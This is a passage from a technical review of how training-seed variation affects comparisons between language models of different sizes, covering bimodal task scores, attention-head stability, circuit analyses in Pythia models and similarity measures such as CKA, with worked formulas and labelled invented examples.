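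Here the spread between runs grows with size. Most 3-layer models apply neither rule consistently and score about 70%. The 6-layer models tend to apply one rule consistently, but the seed affects which one. A seed standard deviation measured at 3 layers would therefore greatly underestimate the spread at 6 layers.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the two groups. When Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy on the addition task with a continuous score based on the model's loss on its worst token, the runs still formed clusters. For MMLU and question formation, they confirmed the split in the loss with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest single-peaked distribution. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model with 10% MMLU data, p was below 0.001. The ordinary training loss of 80 runs had only one peak, so a stable training loss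 doesn't show whether a task score will split.

The addition results also show why the smallest size that can learn a skill is hard to find from single runs. Some runs succeeded with as few as 3 layers, or 2 heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. A study with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

The MMLU experiment is weaker evidence about size. To avoid pretraining a large model 80 times, the team took released Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. All 80 versions therefore share most of one pretraining run. Shared training can hide a lot of seed variation. In the character-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the spread between runs that shared the first half of training was about 63% smaller than between independent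 runs. The larger Qwen model also trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two, which could explain some of the larger model's greater success. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of seeds, giving 80 for both sizes in the main text but 20 for each data mixture with the larger model in an appendix.

### A mean that rises because more runs succeed

Here is an invented task on which every run scores either 10% or 90%, at every size. Only the share of runs in the upper group changes:

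| Size | Share of runs scoring 90% | Mean score | Seed standard deviation | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 14% | 17 points | 10% |
| B | 20% | 26% | 32 points | 10% |
| C | 70% | 66% | 37 points | 90% |
| D | 95% | 86% | 17 points | 90% |

If p is the share of runs in the upper group, then:

> mean = lower score + p × (upper score − lower score)
>
> seed standard deviation = (upper score − lower score) × √(p × (1 − p))

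The mean rises by 40 points from B to C entirely because more runs succeed. Successful runs are no better at C than at B, and neither are failed runs.

If a researcher trains one run at B and one at C, the C run will score 80 points higher 56% of the time, 80 points lower 6% of the time, and the same 38% of the time, so the researcher will never observe a difference of 40 points. Most such studies would report a dramatic new ability at size C, and a few would report that the ability had disappeared.

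Three runs are often too few to detect seed variation at size B. All three land in the same group 52% of the time, which makes the estimated seed standard deviation zero. Even with ten runs, there is an 11% chance that none succeeds.

Changes in the share of successful runs can also make a larger size look worse. In the counting experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that mean accuracy first fell and then rose as they made the models wider. Among runs with at least 50% accuracy, the mean rose throughout. The overall mean dipped because runs were less likely to succeed at the middle widths. A researcher with only the overall mean could not tell this apart from a decline in the skill itself.

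### A separate baseline for each size

If the seed standard deviation depends on model size, a study needs several runs at each size it compares. Using a standard deviation from another size can greatly change how large a gap appears relative to seed variation. In the molecular BERT study, mean validation loss falls from 0.470 in Tiny to 0.136 in Base, a gap of about 78 seed standard deviations using Tiny's value and about 380 using Base's. This gap is large enough that the conclusion is the same with either value, but a gap of 0.003 would be 0.7 standard deviations using Tiny's value and 3.4 using Base's.

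If seed variation shrinks with size, as it does for next-token predictions, a baseline from small models makes the test too cautious for large ones. On the question task, the same baseline would make the test far too lenient. Larger models also don't always have stable scores, as the 1.3-billion-parameter runs in *Physics of Language Models* showed.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimates seed variance from five runs of a 50-million-parameter model, each with a different seed, by subtracting the estimated error due to the limited test set from the variance between runs. Seeds accounted for most of the uncertainty in the loss "at least at this scale", the only size at which the paper measured seed variance. The test-set error fell as models grew, but whether seeds still account for most of the uncertainty in larger models would depend on whether seed variance fell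 as well.

The plot should also show every run as its own point. At size C in the invented example, a bar at 66% with an error bar of 37 points would suggest that runs typically score around 66%, but none does. Sizes A and D have the same standard deviation, but almost every run fails at one size and succeeds at the other. As with the failed Pythia runs, it is better to report failed and successful runs separately, with the share of runs in each group.

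Increasing model size can change the spread of scores across seeds without changing their mean. Suppose 70% of 6-layer models scored 100% on the question task and the rest scored 0%. Their mean would be 70%, the same as for the 3-layer models. Comparing the means would show no effect of size, even though each larger model had started to follow a rule consistently.

Moderate changes in spread are hard to detect, though. With ten runs per size and normally distributed scores, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other before chance is an unlikely explanation (a later section covers tests for unequal variances). A 20% decline, like the one in the Pythia predictions, would be too small to detect in a measure with one value per run.

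### Outputs, scores and representations

None of these studies measured how the seed variance of a representation changes with model size. They compared predictions, losses and task scores, which can behave differently from the model's internal activations.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have very small KL divergence and still have representations that are far from linear transformations of each other, though ordinary training may rarely produce such pairs. Internal differences could therefore stay the same or grow in larger Pythia models even though the divergence falls. Conversely, two runs that make different predictions could differ only in the output layer and not in the activations that feed it.

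The same problem applies to task scores. The failing group on MMLU scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models did not produce answers in the required format. Their activations might still contain enough information to pick out the right answer. A probe could then give similar scores for both groups, and the split in accuracy would reflect answer format rather than a difference in what the models represent.

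The PolyPythias runs could provide some of the missing evidence. For each size, a researcher could calculate the standard deviation of a probe's score across seeds and the average CKA between runs, then compare both with the KL divergence between the same runs. If the runs' activations became more alike as their predictions did, predictions would be a more reasonable guide to representations. Five sizes would allow only a rough comparison, and the analysis would need repeated probes on each run to remove measurement noise.

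When runs on a task fall into two groups, successes and failures, the useful comparison is between those groups at the same model size. If a probe or a measure of geometry separates the runs into the same two groups as the task score, the representations also differ between the groups. This would still be a correlation, so an experiment that changes the model's internals would provide stronger evidence.

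*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses one such method on Pythia models. It takes a checkpoint from before an ability appeared and one from after, and replaces a single head's attention pattern in the earlier checkpoint with the pattern from the later one. It does this for every head and ranks them by how much the replacement changes the probability of the correct token, excluding heads that only learned to attend more to the first token. Repeating the experiment in several seeds at each size would show whether successful runs depend on the same kind of attention pattern, and whether failed runs lack it.

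## Attention heads and circuits across seeds and depths

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models from many seeds and measured how closely each attention head in one run resembles a head in another. They conclude that deeper models vary more from seed to seed.

The study covers 26 configurations. Twenty-four of them combine three depths (2, 4 and 8 layers) with 8 or 16 heads per layer, two optimisers, and the presence or absence of feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. Each of these has 50 runs. The other two are GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, trained with each optimiser from five seeds. In total, the study has 1,210 trained models with between 7 million and 124 million parameters each.

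### Matching heads between runs

An attention head's weights on a prompt form a square table. Each token's row lists the weights that the head gives to that token and to each earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. The tables don't depend on the coordinates of the activation vectors, so researchers can compare them directly between runs.

Head 3 in one run has no special relation to head 3 in another, however, so Bali and colleagues search for the best match:

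1. Choose one run as the anchor, and one of its heads. For a given prompt, compute the cosine similarity between this head's table and the table of every head in the same layer of another run. The similarity is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place.
2. Average each similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best-matching head in the other run.
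4. Repeat for all the other runs and average the results. This is the head's stability.

> stability of a head = average over other runs of the highest prompt-averaged similarity in the same layer

Here is a toy case with one prompt of three tokens and two candidate heads:

| Attention weights | Anchor head | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| From token 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
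| From token 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Similarity to the anchor head | | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The anchor head attends to the preceding token, and head X mostly does too. Head X is the best match, with a score of 0.98. If the best match in a third run scored 0.70, the anchor head's stability would be 0.84.

Head Y makes every token attend to itself, but it still scores 0.33 because the first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree there. This forced agreement raises the average more in short prompts. Two heads that each picked one available token at random at every position would have an average similarity of 0.46 on a 5-token prompt and 0.09 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens and attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the fall occurs because forced and chance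 agreement add less to the average in longer prompts.

### The dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose in the last layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

Some of the heads without a good match at the same depth had one in a different layer. Allowing matches between any two layers raised scores slightly. Most heads still matched a head at the same depth, but heads from the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

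The high scores in the early and late layers may also overstate stability, because several anchor heads can match the same head in the other run. If all eight heads in an anchor layer attend to the preceding token, and the other run has one such head and seven different ones, every anchor head scores close to 1 even though seven heads in the other run have no counterpart. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a layer resemble each other most in the early and late layers and least in the middle. Part of the high stability may therefore arise because almost any head in the layer would have matched. A matching that uses each head only once would show how much of the middle-layer dip remains.

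The optimiser also affects stability. Half the configurations used Adam and half used AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at every step (weight decay). AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward blocks and in all the models without them. It hardly changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Two studies could therefore train models of the same size and similar perplexity but find different amounts of seed variation in their heads.

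The team tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help to determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. This correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with four or more layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (The paper also lists correlations for the 2-layer models, but a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.)

### Does instability grow with depth?

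Bali and colleagues base the claim on the stability gap, the difference between a model's most stable layer and its least stable one. The gap widened with depth, mainly in the 8- and 12-layer models. But the 12-layer models differ from the rest in much more than depth:

| | 2, 4 and 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | C4, 2 billion tokens | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens |
| Vector length | 512 | 768 |
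| Heads per layer | 8 or 16 | 12 |
| Learning rate with Adam | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Learning rate with AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Runs per configuration | 50 | 5 |

The two groups also use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Any of these differences could affect how well heads match, so the 12-layer results are weak evidence about the effect of depth. They don't isolate the effect of the optimiser either, because the AdamW runs had twice the learning rate of the Adam runs. The 2-, 4- and 8-layer models are much better for comparing depths, since they share their training text, vector length and learning rate.

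Even there, the stability gap is a poor measure, because the difference between the highest and lowest values tends to grow with the number of values. If layers' scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution in models of every depth, the expected gap would be 1.1 standard deviations with 2 layers, 2.1 with 4, 2.8 with 8 and 3.3 with 12. The observed dip falls in the middle layers too regularly to be pure chance, but a widening gap alone doesn't show that any layer of a deep model is less stable than its counterpart in a shallow one. Comparing average stability at matching relative depths would avoid this problem.

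Having more heads per layer also tends to raise the best-match score, because there are more candidates to choose from. If similarities to unrelated heads had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 8 would average 0.54 and the best of 16 would average 0.58. Chance alone might explain why the gap was slightly wider with 8 heads than with 16. The number of candidates can't explain why a 12-layer model would look less stable than an 8-layer model with 8 heads, since the 12-layer model has more candidates per layer.

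Finally, each configuration's result depends on a single anchor run, the same weakness as in the PolyPythias comparisons with seed 0. GPT-2 small has only four comparisons, which makes its average noisier. Bali and colleagues released the weights of all their runs, so anyone could repeat the analysis with each run as the anchor in turn and see how much the depth effect varies.

Instability probably increases between 2 and 8 layers, at least with Adam, if only because a 2-layer model has no middle layers. How much it increases, and whether the increase continues in larger models, is unknown. AdamW narrowed the gap, so the increase also depends on the optimiser.

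### Unstable heads and the residual stream

Bali and colleagues also tested whether unstable heads matter. They ablated each head of the anchor run (set its output to zero) and measured how much perplexity rose. Within each layer, they then correlated this rise with the heads' stability. Overall, less stable heads tended to matter more in later layers, but the team calls the correlations "small and somewhat noisy". With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level.

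Redundancy could produce the same pattern. If a head has near-copies in its layer, the copies can compensate when it is removed, and matches for it will also be easy to find in other runs. Stable heads would then look unimportant even if their function is essential.

The team compared the residual stream between runs too. This is the running total of vectors to which each layer adds its output. Its similarity, measured with CKA, was consistently higher than the stability of the heads, and Bali and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain how runs with different heads produce similar outputs. That may be right, but a CKA of 0.9 and a head similarity of 0.7 are on different scales. Comparing them requires the value that each measure gives for unrelated models, which could then be corrected for in the same way as chance agreement in Cohen's kappa. If the best match among unrelated heads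 averages 0.55, an observed 0.70 becomes (0.70 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.33. If it averages 0.20, the same 0.70 becomes 0.63. The study has no such baseline for either measure. (CKA has limits of its own, which the next section covers.)

### Word-sense heads in nine runs

Bali and colleagues compared heads by their attention alone, regardless of function. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, started from the task of disambiguating a noun. In "marinated lamb" or "friendly lamb", a model needs the adjective to tell whether the lamb is food or an animal, so they looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning.

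One test of how well the models separate word senses compares their vectors for "lamb" in different sentences. People rate how related the meanings are, and a model's score is the share of variance in those ratings that the distances between its vectors explain.

In the original Pythia-14M run, the head that attended most strongly to the disambiguating word was in layer 3. Rivière and Trott repeated the search in the nine newer 14M runs, using all 154 checkpoints. In each run, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the word-sense score changed sharply at similar checkpoints. But the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

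The model has six layers, so the head sits either halfway or two thirds of the way up the network. Suppose a study compares one 14M run with one larger run whose corresponding head is halfway up. About half the time, it would find that the head keeps its relative depth as models grow, and otherwise that the head moves down.

Other results in the paper do compare sizes, but with one run at each. At 14M, the heads that Rivière and Trott singled out mostly failed when the clue was a different part of speech, while several heads at 410M still worked after changes in both position and part of speech. Ablating the chosen heads reduced the word-sense score about 30 times as much at 14M as at 410M, but it also removed a larger share of the model's heads at 14M (two of 24, or 8%) than at 410M (six of 384, or less than 2%). Rivière and Trott did not repeat the ablations or the tests with altered sentences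 on the nine seeds, so it's unclear how much of these differences comes from size and how much from the particular runs.

### Timing, position and function

Trott proposes five ways two models might share a mechanism. Their heads might do the same job (function), sit in the same place (position), or appear at the same point in training (timing). The heads might also occupy a similar region of weight or activation space, or connect to other components in the same way, as when an induction head relies on a previous-token head.

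His study of previous-token heads examines their timing and position. At each of 16 checkpoints, he took the head in each run that attended most to the preceding token. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all 36 runs, so size, seed and everything else account for at most 5%. Position was far less regular, and unlike the timing results, the position results changed when he defined previous-token attention differently.

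Trott also compared the differences between sizes with the spread among seeds. He placed the runs on a two-dimensional map according to how strongly their training curves correlated, then calculated a separation ratio for each size:

> separation ratio = average distance from this size's centre to the other centres ÷ average distance of its runs from their own centre

The ratio was 11.4 at 14M, 3.4 at 70M, 2.4 at 160M and 4.0 at 410M. On this map, the sizes differed by more than the seeds did, even at 410M, where the nine runs include the two with jumps in training loss. The ratio is roughly equivalent, for whole training curves, to the standardised size difference for single scores, although reducing the correlations to two dimensions distorts some of the distances.

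Variation between seeds therefore doesn't explain the effect of size on these curves, but the number of heads might. Each point on a curve is the highest value among 24 heads at 14M and among 384 at 410M. Even if individual heads developed the same way at both sizes, the maximum over 384 would tend to rise earlier and peak higher. Repeating the analysis with 24 heads drawn at random from each larger model would show how much of the effect remains.

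Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after step 1,000, so if a change occurs between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed, these studies can't show whether its timing varies within that interval. The learning rate also peaks at about this stage in the Pythia runs, so similar timing across model sizes may partly reflect the shared training schedule.

Neither study tests function across seeds. Trott's heads attend to the preceding token, but he did not check what the models use them for.

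### Circuits found in one run per size

The best-known evidence that circuits stay the same as models grow comes from one training run per model size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024) searched for circuits in the original Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of components that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest of the network receives misleading input.

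In the task they studied in most detail, the model should continue "When Ana and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Ana". Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads pass on this information, which steers the name-mover heads towards "Ana". The name-mover heads then copy that name to the output. Copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

Tigges and colleagues found S-inhibition, name-mover and copy-suppression heads at every model size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. At each stage, the kinds of head they expected generally accounted for over half of the measured effect. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in all the models that had them.

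The individual heads were much less constant. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, with other heads taking over. Since the heads that perform a task can change within one run while task performance holds steady, finding different heads in two runs is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

With only one run per size, a difference between two runs could come from either size or seed. This weakens a finding of similarity less, because if five runs with different sizes and seeds all use the same method, neither size nor seed can have changed it in those runs. But five matching runs can't rule out that a large minority of Pythia runs solve the task in some other way. Pythia has five sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and if only 55% of runs used this method, regardless of size, all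 five would still use it about 5% of the time.

The study found one clear difference in how models of different sizes do the task, but this finding is less secure. The 160M model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated words, while the larger models' circuits had them. The difference could be a quirk of the 160M run, especially since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded that run for its high loss.

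Tigges and colleagues also report that larger models have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The range includes six Pythia sizes, so a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation exceeds that threshold in only one of the four tasks. They averaged circuit size over many checkpoints, which smooths out fluctuations during training but adds no independent runs.

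### Exact circuits depend on the analysis

Comparing circuits component by component runs into measurement noise even before the seed changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats an automated circuit search three times on the same Pythia models, with a fresh draw of inputs each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* separates the edges (connections between components) that turn up under all five of its input conditions from those specific to one condition:

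| Model | Shared edges found in all three draws | Condition-specific edges found in all three draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 1% |
| Pythia-160M | 71% | 1% |
| Pythia-410M | 60% | 1% |

Nearly all the condition-specific edges change from one draw to the next, even though the model stays the same. The shared edges are more reliable, and by themselves they give the correct token 72% to 107% of the probability that the full circuit gives it. But they were harder to recover in the larger models. For this reason alone, circuits compared between two seeds at each size would probably overlap less at 410M, and the drop could be mistaken for greater seed variation.

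The choice of examples also has a large effect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds circuits for different versions of the same task, using the same search method as Tigges and colleagues. Each circuit also worked on the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs. The median edge overlap was 0.54 for those pairs, 0.55 for pairs where only one circuit transferred, and 0.45 where neither did. Edge overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether circuits transfer between versions of a task.

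### Which description can support a claim about scale

A list of exact heads can't support a claim about scale, because head numbers are arbitrary, models of different sizes have different numbers of heads, and the list can change during training or with the choice of inputs. Relative depth is more useful because it applies to models of any size. Bali and colleagues mapped heads from all their configurations and found that the heads clustered by relative depth. But the positions of the word-sense heads split into two groups at one model size, so a claim that a mechanism moves up or down the network needs several runs per size.

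So far, the best-supported difference between model sizes is in timing. Trott's 36 runs provide a seed baseline at four sizes, and timing differs more between sizes than between seeds. The cause is still uncertain because the larger models also have more heads.

People usually care about what heads do, and function is the natural basis for comparing models with different heads. The main risk is describing function so loosely that every model fits the description. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that maps of how heads respond to different tokens have strikingly similar overall shapes across four seeds of one small model, but it also notes a tension between finding universal structure and detecting real differences between seeds. A measure that misses differences between seeds may also miss differences between model sizes.

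A claim about function therefore needs a test that a run can fail. For the missing duplicate-token heads, a researcher could set a threshold in advance for what counts as one, then search for such a head in the circuits of all ten PolyPythias runs at 160M and all ten at 410M. The researcher would then compare the number of runs that have one at each size. If all ten 410M runs had one, at least five of the 160M runs would have to lack one for Fisher's exact test to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. If only three lacked one, p would be 0.21.

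## Comparing representation geometry between models of different widths

Activation vectors are harder to compare between models than attention tables are. Each token's vector has 128 numbers in the 14M Pythia model and 1,024 in the 410M model, and no number in one vector corresponds to any particular number in the other.

Even at equal width, the coordinates of two runs don't line up. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, reorders the numbers in that layer's activation vectors without changing what the network computes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity measure should give the same score after any such reordering, after uniform rescaling, and after rotation, which preserves the distances between the activation vectors of different inputs.

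They don't extend this to every invertible linear map, such as one that stretches some directions more than others. They prove that a measure unaffected by all such maps can't distinguish one representation from another once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs. In a comparison of sizes, the wider model would reach that limit first.

### A score built from comparisons between inputs

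CKA avoids coordinates by comparing the inputs with one another inside each model:

1. Run the same inputs through both models, and subtract each model's average vector from all its vectors.
2. For each model, fill a table with the inner product of every pair of vectors. With n inputs, the table is n by n, whatever the model's width.
3. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and take their cosine similarity.

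> CKA = sum of products of matching entries ÷ √(sum of squares in table 1 × sum of squares in table 2)

This is the linear version, which most studies use. Here is a toy case with three inputs, in which the average vectors are already zero:

| Input | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | 1 |
| dog | (1, −1) | 1 |
| treaty | (−2, 0) | −2 |

In the wide model's table, the entry for "cat" with itself is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the entry for "cat" with "dog" is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. In the narrow model's table, both entries are 1. Multiplying each of the nine entries in one table by the matching entry in the other and adding the results gives 36. The squared entries sum to 40 for the wide model and 36 for the narrow model, so CKA is 36 ÷ √(40 × 36) = 0.95.

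In this example, CKA gives the two models a high score even though the narrow model gives "cat" and "dog" the same vector and the wide model keeps them apart. In the wide model, the direction that separates animals from treaties has three times the variance of the direction that separates cats from dogs. CKA weights directions by the square of their variance, so the animal-treaty direction counts nine times as much.

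### Image networks at several widths

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers that differed only in their seed. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, while the best of several methods based on canonical correlation, an older technique, managed 15.1%. (On transformers, the architecture of language models, the older methods did much better.)

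The team then varied the width and found that networks of the same width became more similar as width increased, with CKA approaching 1. Early layers approached 1 at smaller widths than later layers did. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest ones. This early study therefore had a same-size reference, which many later comparisons lack.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained image classifiers with ten seeds for each combination of width and depth. Small networks had similar representations across seeds. In very wide or very deep networks, many consecutive layers had representations nearly identical to one another, a pattern the researchers call block structure. It appeared in every seed, but the representations inside the block differed greatly from seed to seed.

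A single direction carries most of the variance inside a block. As that direction's share of the variance approaches 100% in both networks, the CKA between them approaches the squared cosine between their activations along their dominant directions, taken as vectors over the inputs. If that cosine is 0.3, CKA is about 0.09, even if the networks agree closely on everything else.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Nguyen and colleagues produced a block structure in narrower networks by giving them less training data, so the structure depends on network size relative to the amount of data. Language models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens may never be large enough relative to their data to develop one, but neither study tested this. Where a block structure exists, CKA would be low between a small network and a very wide one, but it would also be low between two very wide networks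 trained from different seeds.

### Damage that CKA does not register

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used variation between seeds as a baseline for evaluating similarity measures. They took the BERT-Base runs that Zhong and colleagues had released and deleted directions from a layer's activations, starting with those of least variance, until the altered layer was further from the original than the same layers in two different seeds were from each other. They then tested how well a probe could still classify the sentiment of a sentence. On the intact last layer, the probe scored 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

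| Measure | Directions deleted before the distance exceeds that between seeds | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

The Procrustes distance rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. (If the widths differ, padding the shorter vectors with zeros makes the rotation possible.)

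A layer can lose 17 points of probe accuracy and still have a CKA similarity to the original at least as high as another seed's. CKA alone therefore can't establish that two model sizes represent the same information, even if they are at least as similar by that measure as two seeds are.

The canonical correlation measure has the opposite fault. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT run was further from layer 7 of another run than from any other layer of its own network, so changing the seed had more effect than large differences in depth. Ding and colleagues also ranked pairs of representations by distance and by difference in probe accuracy, and correlated the two rankings. Across different layers and seeds, the correlations were about 0.9 for CKA and Procrustes and 0.8 for canonical correlation. When the team instead deleted directions from the representations, the correlation was 0.75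 for CKA and 0.86 and 0.87 for the other two measures. Procrustes was close to the best in both tests, so it is a sensible second measure to report beside CKA.

### A floor that rises with width

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models become more alike internally as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rise with model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some scores would rise with size even if the representations had nothing in common.

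One cause is width. With a limited number of inputs, two sets of unrelated vectors always match a little by chance, and wider vectors offer more chances. If all coordinates are independent and have equal variance, the paper's formula for this chance agreement leads to an approximate floor for CKA:

> CKA of unrelated representations ≈ √(d₁ ÷ (n + d₁)) × √(d₂ ÷ (n + d₂))

Here d₁ and d₂ are the widths and n is the number of inputs. For the widths of the smallest and largest PolyPythias models and 1,024 inputs, it gives:

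| Widths | CKA of unrelated representations |
|---|---|
| 128 and 128 | 0.11 |
| 128 and 1,024 | 0.24 |
| 1,024 and 1,024 | 0.50 |

Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the true floor is usually lower, and a researcher has to measure it. Using more inputs also lowers the floor; with 100,000, the last figure in the table would be 0.01.

Width also inflates CKA between related representations. Gröger and colleagues prove that in a simple model with a fixed true similarity and a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA rises towards 1 as the vectors get wider. This effect may explain some of the increase in CKA with width in the 2019 image networks.

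Greater depth also inflates scores, because studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Two 6-layer models have 36 pairs of layers, and two 24-layer models have 576.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, using the same order for all its layers, so that the two models' vectors no longer belong to the same inputs. Recompute the scores and keep the highest.
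3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and take as the threshold the 95th percentile of the results, with the original score included among them.
4. Rescale the original score, and set it to zero if it falls below the threshold:

> calibrated score = (score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.55 if the threshold is 0.12, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50. The shuffle is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. Words from the same sentence are not interchangeable, so a study of language models should shuffle words in blocks.

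The team applied this calibration to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The raw scores had therefore greatly exaggerated the trend, but a weaker correlation remained after calibration.

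### Neighbours and distances

The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration for one kind of measure, mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, this measure finds the ten closest inputs in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. The overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on width. It is k ÷ (n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, or about 1% here. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

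*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) disputes the emphasis on closeness. The neighbour measure depends only on which inputs are close together, while CKA depends on distances across the whole set of inputs, so comparing the two changes both the range covered and the use of distances. The paper introduces a measure that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into the network with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this score also tended to rise with model capacity.

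The team then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

> weight = exp(−|log(length in model 1) − log(length in model 2)| ÷ τ)

When You et al. reduced τ, which makes the test stricter, the trend with capacity flattened. But the stricter settings are extremely demanding. A 10% mismatch in length gets a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1 and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01, and the smallest τ they used was 0.0001. Two seeds of the same model might well fail at that setting. They don't report a comparison between seeds, so their results can't show whether models of different capacity disagree on distances any more than reseeded models do.

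The calibrated trends have a similar gap. Shuffling corrects for the score that unrelated models would get, but the 2026 re-examination used released language models with only one training run each. Nobody can calculate a standardised size difference for platonic convergence without the standard deviation of the alignment score across seeds. To get it, somebody would have to retrain a language model from several seeds and measure each run's similarity to the same vision model.

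### Excess distance between sizes

Clearing the floor from shuffled inputs shows only that two models have something in common. To measure the effect of size, a researcher also has to subtract the distance that reseeding alone produces:

> excess distance = mean A–B distance − ½ × (mean A–A distance + mean B–B distance)

For CKA, the distance is 1 minus the score. Suppose three runs at each of two sizes give these invented results:

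| Pairs | Number of pairs | Mean CKA | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and small | 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Large and large | 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Small and large | 9 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The small–large distance is 0.25, while the distance between seeds is 0.10 for small models and 0.30 for large ones, so the excess distance is 0.25 − ½ × (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.05. A researcher with one run per size would measure only the 0.25 and could attribute all of it to size, although reseeding accounts for 0.20. Someone who used only the large runs as a reference would conclude that size has no effect, because the small–large pairs are closer than the large–large pairs, and someone who used only the small runs would put the effect at 0.15.

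The formula works because 1 − CKA is half the squared distance between the two models' tables of inner products, once each table is scaled to length one. The expected excess over all possible runs is therefore half the squared distance between the two sizes' average tables. The same algebra links the disagreement between BERT sizes to differences in accuracy on individual items. The expected excess is never negative, though an estimate from a few runs can be. Because all the tables have the same length, a difference in spread between the sizes also creates a small excess by itself, about 0.006 in this example.

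The floor has to be removed before the excess is calculated. If the runs in the table of unrelated representations above were real models, their mean distances would be 0.89 for narrow pairs, 0.50 for wide pairs and 0.76 for mixed pairs. The excess would be 0.07, larger than in the invented example, even though the models had learned nothing in common. An unbiased version of CKA, which Nguyen and colleagues used, suits this calculation better because its score for unrelated representations is close to zero at any width. It leaves out each input's product with itself and corrects for the number of inputs. Shuffling the inputs can then confirm that the floor is gone.

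### Pairs that share a run

The pairs in these averages share runs, so they aren't independent observations. The n runs of one size form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each run appears in n − 1 of them.

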